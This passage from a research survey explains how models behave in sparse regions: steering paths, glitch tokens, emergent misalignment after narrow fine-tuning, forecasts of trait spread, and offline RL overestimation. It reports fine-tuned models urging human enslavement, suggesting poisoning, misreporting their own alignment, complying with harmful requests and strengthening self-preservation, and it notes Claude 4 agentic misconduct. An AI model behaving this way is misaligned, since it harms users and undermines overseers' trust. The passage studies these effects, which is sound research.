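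The effect is consistent but small. When the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along one of them to have the same impact, which is about 5% larger for p = 2.3. The true effect may be bigger, because the estimated directions probably don't match the model's features exactly. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the researchers used directions somewhat misaligned with those features.

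Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus may instead arise because training makes networks robust to small changes, or because later layers return a displaced activation to the set of ordinary ones. All of these explanations imply that small departures from ordinary activations tend to fade in later layers.

### Straight and curved paths

Activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, commonly produces larger departures. For example, adding the average difference between the activations for cheerful and gloomy texts can make a model's writing more cheerful. This moves the activation in a straight line, but activations for ordinary inputs lie near a curved, lower-dimensional set called the activation manifold, so steering often moves the activation away from the manifold.

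In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day is four days after Monday, and averaged its activations at one layer for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either around the loop or straight across it.

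Along the loop, the model's probability shifted through the days in order, but along a straight path across it, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. They ran similar tests with months, letters and ages. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the question was higher than the probability of any single answer.

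The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is unfamiliar because it falls inside the loop, where it is surrounded by examples but not close to any of them, like the empty centre of the ring of labelled points. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint would be 0.22 from the centre. It would be 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, which is almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87).

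Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's predictions departed from those it makes without interference. Averaged over the four tasks, the total departure was 2.8 times as large on the straight paths. This comparison is a little circular, because a path that passes through the average activation for Tuesday can be expected to produce "Tuesday". The researchers therefore also ran the test in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of predictions and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the loop with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

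They found something similar in a small model trained to predict video frames of a car driving up a hill. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the model drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car, but along the curved path the car moved smoothly up the hill.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) worked with answers that have a natural midpoint. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve. They then steered activations from lists with a mean of 300 towards those from lists with a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Halfway along a straight path, the predictions had a mean of 500 but were much too spread out. A path that followed the manifold kept the standard deviation close to 100.

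A model that was partly predicting both endpoints would produce a wider spread. An even mixture of the two bell curves has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. A wider spread can also be a reasonable response to conflicting evidence. When Sarfati and colleagues gave the model a list whose mean changed suddenly from 300 to 700, its predictions also became more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path may therefore lead to something like the model's ordinary state of uncertainty, which is a mistake only because the researchers wanted a confident prediction of 500. The study covers only numbers, and the researchers note that such continuous scales are harder to find in ordinary language.

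In freer text, pushing an activation too far produces incoherence. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, steered two chat models towards traits such as power-seeking. As they increased the strength, the models' preference for the trait at first grew in proportion and then levelled off. The models' ability to answer coherently and relevantly was highest with almost no steering and declined as the strength increased in either direction. Scaling fine-tuning changes up or down gave similar curves. The researchers attribute the decline to activations leaving the manifold, but their evidence is mainly that curves derived from this assumption fit the data well.

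### Valid blends, invalid blends and jumps

What a model produces between two valid cases depends on whether there are other valid cases between them and on whether its output changes gradually or suddenly along the way:

| | Output changes gradually | Output jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cases lie in between | A valid blend, such as an intermediate skin tone | The model skips valid cases, as when it goes from Monday to Thursday without passing through Tuesday |
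| Nothing valid lies in between | An invalid blend, such as a hand with an extra finger | The model gives one valid answer or the other, as with "very" and "in" |

Between known examples, a model's output should ideally jump when the valid cases are separate and change gradually when they are continuous. Training doesn't reliably produce the right behaviour. Diffusion models change too smoothly between clusters, while a language model's output can jump across a continuous scale along a straight path.

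Steering Llama between the same two weekdays gave different results depending on the path. Its predictions moved through the days in order on the curved path but jumped on the straight one. Ordinary text presumably keeps activations closer to the manifold than steering does, so the worst results of straight-line steering may rarely occur in normal use.

The form of the output also affects how visible a blend is. A diffusion model can draw parts of two valid images into one picture. A language model produces probabilities, and if it gives Monday and Thursday 50% each, any single sample will show just one of the days and look normal. Only repeated sampling or inspecting the probabilities will reveal that the model was between the two.

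### Tokens that training hardly touched

A language model also contains vectors that training provided almost no information about. Its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that developers usually choose before training the model. Each token has an embedding, the vector that the first layer receives. The embeddings start with random values, and training adjusts how the model reads a token only when that token occurs in the text.

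If a token never occurs, its input vector never affects the training loss, so every value of the vector fits the training data equally well. The model's response to the token is about as clear a case of undetermined behaviour as a language model offers. (Some models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. Training then does move the vector of a missing token, because it keeps making the token less likely as a prediction, but this teaches the model nothing about how to read it.)

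Glitch tokens are tokens that provoke erratic responses from a language model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes them to tokens occurring too rarely in the training text to form stable embeddings. A tokenizer builds long tokens by merging common shorter ones, and the shorter ones stay in the vocabulary even if they hardly ever occur alone. The tokenizer is also sometimes built from different text than the model later learns from. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined under-trained tokens in three code-writing models. In one of them, StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens came from variable names or parts of them. The paper recommends making tokenizers less dependent on large code repositories.

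*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a blog post from January 2025, describes a search for such tokens in DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. The search excluded tokens with unusual characters from the vocabulary of about 128,000, then tested whether the model could repeat each of the remaining 70,698 in two differently worded prompts. Many of the tokens it failed to repeat were fragments of words. Given "CHANTABILITY", the model answered "MERCHANTABILITY", the word in which the fragment normally occurs. The model had evidently learned something about the fragment in training, but not how to write it alone.

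Other tokens had no such obvious completion. The model read "Nameeee" as various symbols, emojis or abbreviations. When the author asked who "John Nameeee" was, it answered as if the question were about John McCain or John the Baptist, among others. R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, sometimes read the token as the marker that ends its private reasoning, and stopped reasoning. The word "kasarangang", which means "moderate" in the Philippine language Cebuano, often came out as something related to temperature. The author suspects this is because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe climate.

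A few tokens seemed to carry no meaning. The model replaced them with a word that suited the context, a copy of the previous word, or nothing. The author guesses that these tokens almost never appeared in the training text. The search probably missed some cases. A reader pointed out that putting a token in quotation marks can change how the tokenizer divides it, and the author excluded nearly half the vocabulary, including most of the Chinese tokens.

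The problem has continued in later models. Tang, Qi and colleagues treat glitch tokens as a risk to reliability and security in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

### Points with no token

In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins tested points in GPT-J's embedding space that belong to no token. GPT-J is an open model with 50,257 tokens, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers. Nearly all these vectors are about 1 unit from their average, which he calls the centroid. He chose random points at distances of up to 10,000 units from the centroid, inserted each into a prompt in place of a word, and asked the model for a typical definition.

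At the centroid, GPT-J's answer was "a person who is not a member of a group". Most definitions were about group membership out to a distance of about 1 from the centroid. Further out, religious groups, royalty and holes appeared, and between about 2 and 200 many definitions described small, round or pointed objects. Beyond about 500, the definitions were again mostly about groups of people.

Watkins also moved the embeddings of real words away from their usual positions. The word "hatred" kept roughly its normal definition through small and moderate shifts. With larger shifts, the definition became a period of time, and then a person who belongs to a group. This resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found later, in that the meaning held through moderate shifts before changing to something unrelated.

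GPT-3 gave similar definitions for glitch tokens, though Watkins could not inspect its embeddings. It defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a person outside the dominant culture. In GPT-J, many glitch tokens have embeddings unusually close to or far from the centroid, probably because training barely changed their random initial values.

Readers objected that the strange definitions might be a side effect of layer normalisation, in which GPT-J rescales each vector before processing it. A vector thousands of times further out than any real embedding might disrupt that step, and the definitions would then be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

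Watkins replied in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* with a test that used no artificial vectors. A colleague asked the base version of GPT-4 to define an empty pair of quotation marks, and it answered, "A person who is not a member of the clergy". Watkins also repeated the original experiment on fifteen other base models, from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B. Nine of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, gave that definition word for word at some distance from the centroid. The replies to empty quotation marks show that models can give such answers without artificial vectors, but they don't rule out that normalisation affects the answers at extreme distances.

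Watkins offers no firm explanation, but the prompt seems to matter at least as much as the inserted point. When he began the prompt with "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions near the centroid became "'to be' or 'to become'". This suggests that a model with no usable information about a word falls back on the definition that the rest of the prompt makes most likely. That would resemble the drift towards the best constant guess in classifiers, except that the default changes with the context. It would also fit DeepSeek's replacement of some tokens with any plausible word.

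A default of this kind doesn't explain why so many models mention the same few institutions. Watkins considered whether church and genealogical records might be unusually common in the training text, but he was not convinced, because the Church of England appeared far more often than the Roman Catholic Church, which is many times larger.

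## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour in other domains

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset adds labels in one small part of a model's semantic space, but it changes parameters that the model uses everywhere. Behaviour can therefore shift on questions unrelated to the new data. Recent measurements show that part of this effect follows a simple formula, although some of the shifts are so large and strange that behaviour in sparse regions can seem unpredictable.

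### Harmful answers from insecure code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the research nonprofit Truthful AI came across the effect while testing how well language models can describe themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned several large models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. The data consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, and nothing in it marked the code as insecure.

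The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

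The model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as "What's your wish?", much more often than "jailbroken" models, which had been fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Losing the habit of refusing would not by itself explain that difference.

Smaller models seemed less susceptible to emergent misalignment. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers at a lower rate, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment appears consistently in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not in models with fewer than 70 billion. But researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

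### A persona feature inside GPT-4o

A persona is a pattern of behaviour, consistent across tasks, that a short description such as "sycophantic" can capture. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect in GPT-4o to personas that the model learned in pretraining.

The OpenAI team first showed that fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each question. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any one field caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded bad advice.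 A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something the model already represented.

To find it, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from a set of 2.1 million. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They then steered the model along each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

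The strongest of the ten features was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed them. These results suggest how a narrow dataset could have such a wide effect. Fine-tuning rewards changes that make the training answers more probable. Strengthening a persona that gives bad advice does this, and it also makes the persona's other behaviours more likely.

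The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training answers were wrong, its activity had already risen substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong.

After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another field may therefore suppress the spread of a bad behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. The researchers claim easy repair only for this kind of misalignment.

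### Old bird names and the 19th century

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change behaviour this widely. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with three passes over 208 examples. Each prompt was "Name a bird species", and each answer was a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century. When asked how many states the United States has, it said 38, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

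"Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" uses the term "weird generalization" for cases where narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in unrelated domains, and treats emergent misalignment as one instance. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia began to behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. In another, a model fine-tuned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

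The bird names fit at least two descriptions of the assistant equally well. It might answer all questions as if it were in the 19th century, or only questions about birds. The new data therefore don't determine how it will answer questions about telegraphs. If the model's earlier training favoured the first description by 100 to 1, the 208 bird names leave those odds unchanged.

Betley and colleagues suggest why the first description might be more likely from the outset. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers but presumably none who sound Victorian only when naming birds, so the general persona may be simpler for the model to represent. This would be an example of the same simplicity bias that made image classifiers favour colour. They cite related work on bad medical advice, in which learning to be harmful only about medicine required larger parameter changes than learning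 to be harmful in general.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests a similar rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave elsewhere. The rule fits the bird-name result well in hindsight, but it is less clear that anyone would have applied it to a list of Israeli dishes beforehand. Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory for predicting such effects. The outcome also depends on the model. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the bird-name experiment had a much weaker effect on an open-weight model and no significant effect on Qwen3-8B.

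### Three explanations for the spread

The persona account has two main rivals, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What fine-tuning changes | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| A shift in persona | Which learned character the assistant resembles | Conduct and self-description that match, and an intact ability to play other characters |
| Overlapping features | Features whose directions lie close to those in the training data | More misalignment from data that lie closer to toxic features, with no need for a coherent character |
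| Persona-model collapse | The model's ability to keep characters apart | Cruder and less consistent role-play, whatever the character |

Experiments on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters support the persona account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on bad medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of its answers were misaligned. They then looked for features that had become more active and seemed related to manipulation, sarcasm or jailbreaks. About a fifth of these candidates caused misalignment when added to a model that had shown none. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%. Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect.

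The harmful features had different effects. In response to the same question, Gemma 2 9B produced megalomania, rigid views on gender or the rhetoric of mass mobilisation, depending on the feature. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web pages that most activated the harmful features, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same pages did change their behaviour, so the format or phrasing of the data seems to matter as well as the subject.

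A model fine-tuned on harmful data can give harmful answers and still identify as aligned, although it should identify as misaligned if fine-tuning selected a single malicious character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showing each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asking which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, the model trained on legal advice gave a harmful answer 92% of the time, about as often as the one trained on medical advice.

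The insecure-code model even failed to identify most of its harmful answers as its own. Given one of them and an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely response only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. By contrast, the original GPT-4o model trained on insecure code acknowledged some misalignment, rating its own alignment at 40 out of 100. The persona account is consistent with these results if fine-tuning strengthens some traits and not others, but it didn't predict which datasets would produce which pattern.

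The overlap account relies on superposition rather than on a character. In superposition, a model has more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the cosine of the angle between a feature for bad medical advice and a toxic feature is 0.3, moving the activation by 1 along the first also moves it by 0.3 along the second. Similarly, pushing words towards "beautiful" in the Llama models changed those words' ratings on other scales. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), whose work Vetter and colleagues summarise, found that datasets were more likely to cause emergent misalignment when their features lay close to toxic ones.

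*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues (2026) in which distance also mattered. A prompt's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted how harmful the answer would be afterwards. The relation between distance and harm was different when a model was prompted to play an evil character, which counts against a general switch to an evil persona. This doesn't refute the persona account altogether, since features for related character traits may lie close together because the same characters tend to have them.

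Costa and Vicente propose the collapse account. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and answer 30 questions about morality ten times each on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared four large models before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after insecure code and 48% after secure code. On average, their measure of how consistently a model answered the same question in the same role fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

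None of the models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still answered all 300 questions correctly in a task that required looking up numbers in a table, so the change was not simply a loss of capability. Fine-tuning on secure code produced much of the same change, so part of the effect comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The characters' average answers moved further apart after fine-tuning on insecure code, which suggests that the models were exaggerating the characters and playing them erratically more than confusing them with one another.

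The researchers also looked inside one model, Qwen3-235B, by recording its activations for 1,000 characters. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction. If the variance is spread equally over three directions, PR is 3, and if it all lies along one, PR is 1. Moving every character's activation by the same amount leaves PR unchanged, so a uniform shift towards evil could not lower it. At the last layer, PR was 10.5% below the original model's after insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two was only about half a point. In smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, PR rose after narrow fine-tuning, including in models that stayed aligned, so the narrowing may not be general.

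Another explanation, proposed in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, is that fine-tuning removes the controls added after pretraining and moves the model back towards its original state as a predictor of text. Fine-tuning does seem to have some of this effect, but that can't be the whole cause of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and found about as much emergent misalignment as in the safety-trained version. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not cause it in either version.

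The explanations are compatible, and some evidence supports each. Researchers can't yet use any of them to predict how often a model fine-tuned on a new dataset will misbehave on a given subject.

### A line that relates two domains

Researchers can make such a forecast without knowing the mechanism. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence so far that traits spread in a regular pattern. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, they measured how often a fine-tuned model showed a trait in the domain of its training data and in other domains, then looked for a relation between the two rates.

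The study examined two traits, unsafe advice and sycophancy. For unsafe advice, the researchers trained models on answers about either medicine or extreme sports and tested them on both, as well as on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself repairs and social problems. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sport. The five models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which isn't a transformer. For each model they varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) over six orders of magnitude, so in some runs the model learned the trait thoroughly and in others it barely learned it.

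The relation is close to a straight line once both rates are on the probit scale. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit, Φ⁻¹, turns a share back into a position on the curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formula is

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the rate in the trained domain, p_out is the rate in another domain, α is the intercept and β is the slope. Each pair of domains has its own α and β.

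Take an invented pair with α = −0.5 and β = 0.5. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of questions in the trained domain, the formula gives −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which corresponds to a rate of about 50% in the other domain. The table adds other rates, and a flatter line with the same intercept:

| Rate in the trained domain | Predicted rate elsewhere, slope 0.5 | Predicted rate elsewhere, slope 0.25 |
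|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 23% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 40% |
| 98% | 70% | 51% |

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, the runs from all five models fell close to a shared line for each pair of domains. The line from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs had an R² of 0.97. R² was at least 0.9 in all ten pairs for unsafe advice and in all four pairs for sycophancy with legal training data.

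A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to known results, so they also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. Across 90 such tests, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. Holding out a whole family of models, which changed the test only for the two Qwen models, lowered the medians slightly, to 0.65 and 0.92.

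In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than a constant guess at the held-out model's own average. That is a demanding comparison, because a forecaster would not know the average in advance. The lowest R² was −6.81, for Olmo 3 trained on sports and tested on cooking. Its rates on cooking barely varied, so even small errors could make R² very negative, but the typical error was still 14 percentage points. From sports to medicine, Olmo 3's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

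The rates also depend heavily on how answers are judged. The main judge, a language model with detailed safety instructions, rated up to 98% of a model's answers in the trained domain as unsafe. Under the stricter definition of misalignment from the original insecure-code work, the highest rate was about 25%. The relation was nearly linear under both, so a forecaster can use either definition but has to use the same one to calibrate the line and to make the forecast.

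### Training only the later layers

Developers often limit how far fine-tuning can move a model, for example by penalising large weights or by training only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, such limits mostly reduced a trait's spread to other domains by making the model learn less of the trait, rather than by confining it to the trained domain. Across the settings they tried on the larger Qwen model, the slope of the line relating the trait's strength in one domain to its strength in another varied by at most 0.13 for any pair of domains.

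Changing which layers they trained had a larger effect. They trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the flatter slope in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

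A flatter slope can still mean more spread at some rates. In the invented example, the line with a slope of 0.25 predicts a higher rate in other domains whenever the rate in the trained domain is below 50%. The researchers therefore also compared runs that had learned the trait equally well, to within two percentage points. Over all comparisons, training the last layers reduced unsafe answers in other domains by a median of only 2 points. Where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the trained domain, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers did better in 94% of comparisons.

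Sycophancy was an exception. It appeared in other domains nearly as often as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that the other domains hardly count as different.

Nobody has explained why depth matters for unsafe advice. When the researchers steered activations at different depths, the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. This is some evidence against the idea that later layers simply have less access to the features that cause broad misalignment, because steering might then have shown the same pattern as training. The method may also restrict the spread of useful skills. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the later layers again gave flatter slopes on other kinds of text.

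### Trained character that weakens in agentic work

Developers sometimes have the opposite problem, when a trait they want everywhere appears only in the setting where they trained it. Claude 4's harmlessness training had a shortage of agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with software tools instead of answering a single message. This shortage and the misconduct that followed suggested that good conduct in chat may not carry over to such tasks.

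A test on three open models with four to eight billion parameters shows the weakening more directly. Versions of each model were trained to have a particular character, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, and a classifier then predicted the character from the model's writing. On ordinary chat answers, the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on the text of emails that the same models sent at the end of tasks involving tools. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character survived in the emails.

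The classifier was trained on chat answers, so emails may be harder for it to judge. To separate this effect from that of the agentic setting, the experimenter asked the models to draft the same emails without the tools and the agentic instructions. The models regained most of the lost character, so the agentic setting accounted for most of the loss and the email format for the rest. The models were small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

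This weakening may be compatible with emergent misalignment. Tests of emergent misalignment usually change the subject but keep the form of a user's question and an assistant's answer, whereas the email test changed the form. Behaviour may spread easily between subjects and less easily between forms. That would also fit the finding that training on question-and-answer pairs misaligned models that training on ordinary web pages did not. Behaviour can still spread between forms, since training on stories about well-behaved AIs improved Claude's conduct in agentic tests.

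*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that learned behaviour spread less beyond the role given in the training system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) when that role was far from the model's default persona. The distance between the role and the default persona predicted which of several training prompts would lead to wider spread, but not how wide the spread would be.

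### Forecasts with and without calibration

Mukherjee and colleagues' method predicts how often a new model will show a trait in one domain from how often it shows that trait in the domain it was trained on. The method also needs a line fitted to earlier models for the same two domains, and it requires a trait that someone has already thought to measure. Its predictions are usually within about 10 percentage points of the actual rate, but forecasts made without these inputs are much weaker.

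Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how much weaker. They took 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, and strengthened them one at a time in three models. Each time, they recorded the effect on the other 23. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change. The researchers then tested several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning:

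| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the test materials but no results | about 0.35 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

Running the experiment on other models again gave the best forecast. The third row shows that many side effects hardly depend on which trait was trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, these side effects tended to move the model back towards its state before post-training, much as the "unfiltered" reading of emergent misalignment suggests. The training method also mattered, since the side effects of reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on examples of the same trait.

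Training for several harmless-looking traits had worrying side effects in all three models. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once and note that the training answers never show only one trait, so some of these effects may come from other cues in the text. They recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if it looks benign.

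The same fine-tuning can have opposite effects depending on the model it starts from. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

Researchers can therefore often predict how much a known trait will spread to a known domain once they have calibrated the relation on similar models. They are still surprised by which traits change. A line fitted to unsafe advice would not have predicted the change in the model trained on bird names, because nobody testing that model for harm would have thought to ask it how many states there are.

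## Why optimisation leads into regions with little data

A gross error on one input in a thousand may do little harm if people choose inputs without regard to the model's output, but it matters much more when a program searches for the input that the model scores highest. Suppose the model gives one input in a thousand a score far above any input's correct score. A random input has a 0.1% chance of being one of these wrongly scored inputs. The highest-scoring of 1,000 random inputs has a 63% chance, and the highest-scoring of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

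### How a search selects overestimates

This can happen even without gross errors in the estimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with an error drawn from the standard normal distribution. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that alternative should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

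The gap widens with more options. If ten untested actions are all worth 1 and each estimate has an independent error of this kind, the best-looking action will appear to be worth about 2.54. With 1,000 such actions, the figure rises to about 4.24. A learned function's errors on similar inputs usually rise and fall together, which makes the gap smaller, but a real search often covers far more than 1,000 options.

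In these examples all the options are equally good, so the chosen one is worth less than its estimate but no less than the others. The search can do worse when the worse options have larger errors. Suppose there are also ten well-tested actions, each worth 1.5, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The highest estimate among them is about 1.65, so an untested action has the highest estimate overall about 95% of the time, and the search then chooses an action worth 1 instead of 1.5. Labels keep nearby errors small, but in a sparse region the errors can be large in either direction, and a search for high scores picks out the estimates that are too high.

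### Learning from a fixed record of actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without letting it try anything new. Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Suppose the record shows that action a in situation s earned a reward r and led to situation s′. The method then moves Q(s, a) towards

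r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The record supplies r and s′, but it may contain no example of a′ in s′. In that case Q(s′, a′) is whatever the network happens to return there. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

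Repeated updates make the overestimation worse. Suppose every action earns 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so each action's true value is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. In each situation, the data include one action and omit ten, and the network's estimates for those ten equal its estimate for the recorded action plus independent standard normal errors. Even if the recorded action starts at its correct value of 1, the highest estimate among the unrecorded actions is 2.54 on average. The first update raises the recorded action's value to 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.54 = 2.38. The estimates for the unrecorded actions then scatter around 2.38, so the next two updates give 3.63 and 4.75, and the value eventually settles near 14.8.

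Overestimates also accumulate as they spread backwards from one situation to those that lead to it, including situations the training data covers well. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and Fu, 2019) identifies this accumulation as a key source of instability in off-policy Q-learning.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. They trained agents on three records of a million steps each: one with very varied actions, one from an expert, and one that a second agent was producing as it learned. In all three cases, the agent trained on the record did much worse than the agent whose actions were recorded. The agent trained on the expert's actions soon learned to take different ones, and its value estimates diverged.

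The third record gives the clearest evidence, because both agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm. Only one of them chose the actions. When it overrated an action, it tried the action, received a lower reward than it had estimated and lowered the estimate. The other agent could not test its overestimates because it did not choose which actions to try.

### Penalising unseen actions

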